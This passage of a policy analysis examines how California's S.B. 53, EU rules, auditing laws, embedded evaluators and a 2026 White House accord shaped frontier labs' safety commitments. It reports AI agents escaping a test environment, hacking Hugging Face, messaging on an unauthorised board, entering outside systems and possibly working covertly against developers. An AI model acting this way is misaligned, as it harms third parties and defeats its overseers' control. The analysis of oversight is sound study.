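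This is a critic's reading. A more charitable one is that separating the two documents lets a lab keep making ambitious promises without risking a fine whenever it falls short. If one document had to serve both purposes, the lab might promise only what its lawyers would accept.

In February 2026, less than two months after California's S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. The law presumably did not require Anthropic to justify the change, because that policy was not its legal framework, but the company published its reasons anyway. The law therefore did little to protect the promise that mattered most to many of Anthropic's supporters. It probably did not cause the company to drop the promise either, because Anthropic's reasons would have applied without any Californian law.

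Anthropic's separate framework is still the best available evidence that enforcement encourages labs to make modest legal promises. But it is only one case, and Anthropic's voluntary policy was unusually demanding. A lab with a weaker voluntary policy had less to gain from writing a separate framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced the first prominent accusation under S.B. 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in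 place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal advisory group. But the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it relied on substitutes because it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy.

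Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored S.B. 53, did not think the wording was ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation, so there was no official finding on who was right.

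If OpenAI's defence works, a lab benefits from unclear wording in its safety framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and interpreting safety frameworks the same way would remove much of that benefit. Labs cannot know whether a court will do so until one considers a case.

The episode also shows that enforcement has some effect. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the model's safety report and responded to the allegation as a question of legal compliance. A year earlier, it could have treated the same complaint as a public relations matter.

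Google had a similar dispute that month. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated mode had been running on a new model all along. Words like "material" let the company decide when its promise applies, whether or not it chose them for that reason.

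### Incidents that fell outside the rules

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by two models that OpenAI was testing, did not trigger S.B. 53's disclosure rules. OpenAI itself revealed the attack. Under the law as passed, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier draft, from before legislators narrowed these categories, might have covered the attack.

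In August OpenAI, which had once opposed S.B. 53, asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for attempts to get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This monitoring requirement closely fits the Hugging Face attack but would leave out many other failures. Still, the request suggests that OpenAI doesn't only want weaker rules.

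Without waiting for an amendment, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The case rests on public nuisance and the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had told the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

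A lab would find its legal risks hard to predict from this case, because the law written for frontier models did not require a report, yet the company still faces a lawsuit under much older and broader laws. The complaint also draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, which is close to what critics of the June order feared. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of withholding the full list of incidents it knew about. A lab could just as easily conclude that the legal risk comes from disclosing only some incidents, rather than from disclosing voluntarily at all.

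The EU's reporting duty is broader, but its limits are unclear. Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the attack on Hugging Face sounds like one. However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. OpenAI said that the attack involved GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that it had not released. A company could argue that the duty does not cover the unreleased model. Officials could answer that the Code's security rules apply to models in development, so its reporting rules should too. But if a lab decides that the duty does not apply, it will not file a report, and officials may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

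### California's auditing laws

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that aim to create a trustworthy auditing profession for AI. A.B. 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet rules on independence. For example, an auditor may not assess its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past year. S.B. 813 creates a higher, optional tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations.

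Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor. S.B. 813 instead gives labs an incentive to do so, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers don't yet know how much protection this gives. Since California is already suing OpenAI, labs might find even a little protection worth paying for.

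Audits would help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, since auditors must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards. They would help less with weak standards, because an auditor who checks a lab against a vague framework will usually find that the lab has complied. A lab that expects audits also has one more reason to keep its framework vague. Labs also choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them.

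A panel of experts that Newsom convened proposed remedies for both problems in November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommended compulsory testing by independent auditors and suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to labs. The panel also proposed shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards. Labs could still write their own frameworks, but they could not avoid a baseline requirement by leaving it out of them.

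Legislators cannot introduce bills based on these proposals until they return on 7 December. One proposal would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, two years after Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. California's policy has therefore changed a good deal since 2024, though since S.B. 53 it has moved steadily towards stricter rules. A lab that expects stricter rules has less reason to delay its safety spending than one that expects a repeal.

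### How secure are these laws?

President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override it. S.B. 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks after the order and was still in force in November 2026, when the governor's experts proposed to build on it. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state laws, but by November Congress had not replaced them with a federal framework.

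Congress could still pass a law that overrides some or all of S.B. 53. S.B. 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal agency. That exception has attracted little attention, but it could matter more now that national security agencies must write demanding terms into their AI contracts. If the federal government creates a comparable duty to report incidents, California can let labs meet that duty instead of reporting twice.

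There is little sign that labs put off the cost of complying with S.B. 53, although the theory of waiting predicts that they would when a law is under this kind of threat. Anthropic had its compliance framework ready before the law took effect, and OpenAI later asked for a stronger law. But complying with S.B. 53 costs little, because a lab mostly has to write down what it already does. The laws' survival so far is therefore weak evidence of how labs would respond if a more expensive duty, such as compulsory audits, were under the same threat.

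The EU has changed its timetable too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Two months later, Kodama and Chen still gave August 2026 as the date when the Commission would begin to enforce those duties. A frontier lab could reasonably take the delay as a sign that European deadlines can move, but not as a reason to stop preparing for its own.

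### One common framework or several?

The rules differ quite a lot on paper. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The EU's threshold for frontier models is 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's. The EU also requires labs to assess the risk that a model will manipulate people on a large scale. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that only a few models were thought to exceed California's threshold, so some large models were subject only to the European rules.

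These differences do not seem to have made labs' practices diverge much. Most are differences of degree, so a lab can satisfy every version by meeting the strictest. A lab that reports every incident within two days meets New York's deadline and all of the Code's, and it also meets California's unless lives are in imminent danger. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat signing the Code, or working with the federal testing body, as enough to comply with state rules. The state did not go that far, but the request suggests that at least one lab would rather follow a single set of rules than look for the weakest in each place.

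The laws have so far pushed labs towards the same kind of document without making it very demanding. Meta is an exception because it refused to sign the Code, though the AI Act still binds it. A wider gap has opened at Anthropic between its legally enforced framework and its voluntary policy. The requirements for outside evaluation in the EU and Illinois may have more effect, because a lab usually sells the same model everywhere. Once it has paid for an independent evaluation in one market, it gains little by ignoring the results in the others.

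## Why did labs add commitments in autumn 2026 while federal policy was unsettled?

If unpredictable rules discourage labs from making safety promises, labs should have made few in autumn 2026. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, advocates asked President Trump on 9 September to release the framework for reviewing new models, which the White House was still keeping secret. Three weeks later, his administration seemed to change course. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the president ordered a scheme for government scrutiny of models in June, then endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing" in September.

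Between September and early December 2026, the leading labs called for slower AI development, let outside evaluators into their offices and signed a new set of voluntary commitments. This counts against the simple view that policy uncertainty by itself stops labs from promising more. The labs' reasons are harder to determine, because a frightening accident, two planned stock market listings and an election all came within a few months.

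### The September calls to slow down

Some people at the labs were already saying publicly that AI was moving too fast. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model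 safe, but did not propose halting training. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. This matches the division in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy between what the company will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

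Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay the same day. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, while Musk said only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. President Trump was hostile, and within three days he had called fear of AI a "hoax", The New Indian Express reports in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The labs therefore did not make the first promises of the autumn at the White House's request.

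The international step includes a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to Cold War caps on missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. American labs would have the same trouble checking on one another. Amodei puts evaluators first mainly because they could verify any later promise to slow down.

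OpenAI's position on regulation had been changing too. It once opposed S.B. 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards for advanced AI in September. California's attorney general had opened his investigation of OpenAI in August, so the company may partly have wanted to look cooperative. Lobbying positions are also easier for a company to reverse than almost any other commitment.

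The largest sacrifice came later, on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces his post. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have needed some of that time anyway. But a lab in a close race cannot recover six weeks, so the delay was more than a written promise.

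### Evaluators inside the labs

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR the access Amodei had promised. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even the architecture when the stakes justify it.

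OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three other research groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

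The terms differ a good deal, even within one lab.

| Arrangement | Who may publish | What the lab may hold back | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, without approval | Passages in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | No end date announced |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | SecureBio, but only with Anthropic's approval | Potentially the whole review | A review of one chapter of a risk report |
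| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Confidential information | Six weeks |

Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally, and the reported terms include no minimum period, so it could presumably end the arrangement. Doing so would bring bad publicity, since METR could disclose that it had lost access. OpenAI has less need of a right to withdraw because it can let a pilot expire, which would attract far less attention than revoking the evaluators' access.

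Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an unusual rule from Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had not confirmed a statement, but not whether the statement was alarming.

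Several researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed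 in October.

Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September. If he is right to read this as a retreat, the vague federal accord gave OpenAI an easier standard than the one its chief executive had set. That would be a drawback of weak rules, and a stable accord this vague could have had the same effect.

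Anthropic had not offered its terms freely either. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. CNA, citing one person familiar with the talks, adds that Anthropic then became more open. The difficulty is real because details of how a lab trains a model can be both commercially valuable and important for judging the model's risks.

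### Can evaluators be independent of the labs?

Labs choose their evaluators and control what those evaluators can access, whether or not the labs pay them. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told KSL that such arrangements leave internal teams and hired evaluators open to undue pressure. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said in the Los Angeles Times that until companies make their measures firm and public, auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

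Other critics allege closer ties between Anthropic and its evaluators. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, says that METR gets part of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Hot Air goes much further and claims that Anthropic and its circle control all the institutions that would do the evaluating.

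That last claim is hard to reconcile with METR's record. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and can criticise Anthropic without permission. It states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. The subtler problem is that METR needs the labs' goodwill to do its work. Family and funding ties would also matter to an outsider deciding whether to trust a favourable report, even if they did not influence it.

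Anthropic itself says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that $200 million a year may not make it dependent, but few people would call a contractor of that size disinterested. Having someone else assign and pay the evaluator, roughly as California's expert panel suggested in November, would avoid most of these problems.

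### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business includes xAI. The text is 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking other systems
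- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies will also meet to agree on standards, and they accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law one day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the president told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

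Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. None of the four layers sets a threshold at which a lab must hold back a model, and the public has no right to see an auditor's findings. Sarah Myers West, who has advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on AI, told KSL that even the 2023 voluntary commitments had more specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

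On 3 December the administration met the signatories and announced deadlines, which CNA lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

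These dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they don't set a standard for how well it must act. A company could hire a lenient auditor in December and write undemanding standards in January. California's auditing laws at least define what makes an auditor independent. Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators at work, so the other signatories probably have more to do before the December deadline.

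David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader who called the accord no substitute for law, told KSL that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks" and that serious safety problems lie in the near term. The first deadline falls three months after the signing. By Robinson's estimate, a lab could release more than one new generation in that time, and a signatory that ignored the deadline would face no penalty.

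### Would antitrust law block a joint slowdown?

A single lab can decide on its own to delay a model or invite an evaluator, but an agreement among several labs to slow down is legally riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see a pact between labs as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Labs could face private lawsuits as well as government action. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which shelters some joint research, offers only partial protection.

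Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different measures. Altman is right about measures a lab can take alone, which include nearly everything the labs did that autumn. But a lab that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pause commitment. An agreement between labs would address that problem directly, but it is also the kind of measure most exposed to antitrust law.

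Antitrust law may be strict but clear about outright agreements between labs to limit progress. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding, and labs' lawyers would probably expect a similar ruling. The law is less certain about milder cooperation, such as agreeing on common tests or on what a model must pass before release. A cautious lawyer might advise against some of that cooperation even if a court would eventually allow it, so clearer rules here could increase safety work without being stricter or more lenient.

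The government has not clarified what antitrust law allows the companies to agree on. Through the accord, the president encouraged the six companies to meet regularly and set standards, but a voluntary accord cannot exempt them from the Sherman Act. After they signed it at a White House lunch, the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The investigation concerns dangers to consumers, not collusion, but companies that have just learned of it may still be reluctant to make agreements with competitors that might break antitrust law.

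A waiver calls for care because labs could use a safety agreement to protect their lead or keep prices up. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for AI behind such a waiver, according to the Los Angeles Times. A narrow exemption that covered specified safety measures, with officials present at the meetings, would reduce these risks while still letting labs slow down together.

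### What the labs want from Congress

Amodei's second essay sets out principles for a federal law. According to Hot Air, he would require a risk assessment before a lab trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and would let the government block training, internal use or commercial release through a defined administrative process. This would be far stricter than the accord and more predictable than the June order, which had no such process.

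In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's views on federal law. Amodei wants it to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further in most areas, and he thinks that complying with it should not protect a lab from being sued, although labs usually find limits on state law and protection from lawsuits attractive. He also supports three pending bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as ways to restrain China's progress while American labs slow down. Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but doubts that risk assessments would constrain labs, since Anthropic has already written one framework for S.B. 53 and another for itself.

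The White House's proposals to preempt state laws, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), take the opposite approach. The draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan falls somewhere between the two, so labs could not tell in autumn 2026 whether Congress would pass a strict law, a weak one or none.

### Why did the labs promise more?

Public incidents were probably the main reason. In the July attack, according to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta also reported an incident. The new commitments closely match these events. The accord specifically mentions models that hack other systems, and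 OpenAI's assessors will study covert misbehaviour during training and internal use. Labs that simply wanted good publicity could have chosen commitments less closely tied to their own failures.

Pressure also grew in September, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that brought worries about AI to a much wider audience, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The resignation may have influenced when Amodei published. It is less likely to have changed what labs thought, because Altman said pacing had already been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

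Many critics suspected that the labs wanted to impress investors. Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft for its stock market listing when the essay appeared, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company calling for restraint was also winning the race. A listing gives a lab a reason to look responsible, but investors also want growth, which a slowdown threatens, so the listing explains the publicity better than it explains Anthropic's six-week delay. Anthropic announced that delay after its shares had begun trading, and OpenAI made its promises while postponing its own listing.

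Competition from cheaper models, especially open-weight ones that anyone can download, might explain why a leading lab asks for a law that binds everyone, but not why it would accept evaluators or delays that its cheaper rivals can avoid. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would burden newcomers most and that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. Alberto's observation that two American companies dominate the frontier seems more relevant, since a lab with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind.

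The remaining explanation is the prospect of new laws. The labs made their first promises less than two months before the midterm elections, and KSL reports that some critics saw them as an attempt to win favour before the political climate changed. Senators from both parties had begun to propose forms of oversight. The theory that firms regulate themselves to forestall a law predicts this behaviour. The administration also had a reason to show that companies could police themselves, because it opposes new rules.

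Amodei's conduct doesn't fit the theory well. A company trying to head off regulation would hardly ask Congress for the power to stop it from training a model. In the September essay, he gave a simpler reason for acting before any law: passing laws takes time, and AI is advancing very quickly. The theory better fits the accord and perhaps OpenAI, which offered less than it had promised and described its offer as meeting the accord.

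To the extent that the prospect of a law mattered, the threat of regulation led labs to add commitments before they knew its details. Federal policy was as hard to predict in September 2026 as it had been in June, but by September labs had more reason to expect that any surprise would be a stricter rule. In early 2025, after the Biden order was revoked, the likely surprise was a weaker one. Labs can add promises when they expect stricter rules and drop them when they expect weaker ones, even if they are equally uncertain about the rules in both cases.

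The theory of waiting also allows for most of the autumn promises, even under uncertainty. A lab loses little by ending a six-week pilot or no longer sharing its offices, so it had no need to wait for Congress to decide. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will end in spring 2027, only a few months into the new Congress. If a federal law looks unlikely by then and OpenAI still extends the assessors' access, fear of legislation will be a less convincing explanation for letting them in.
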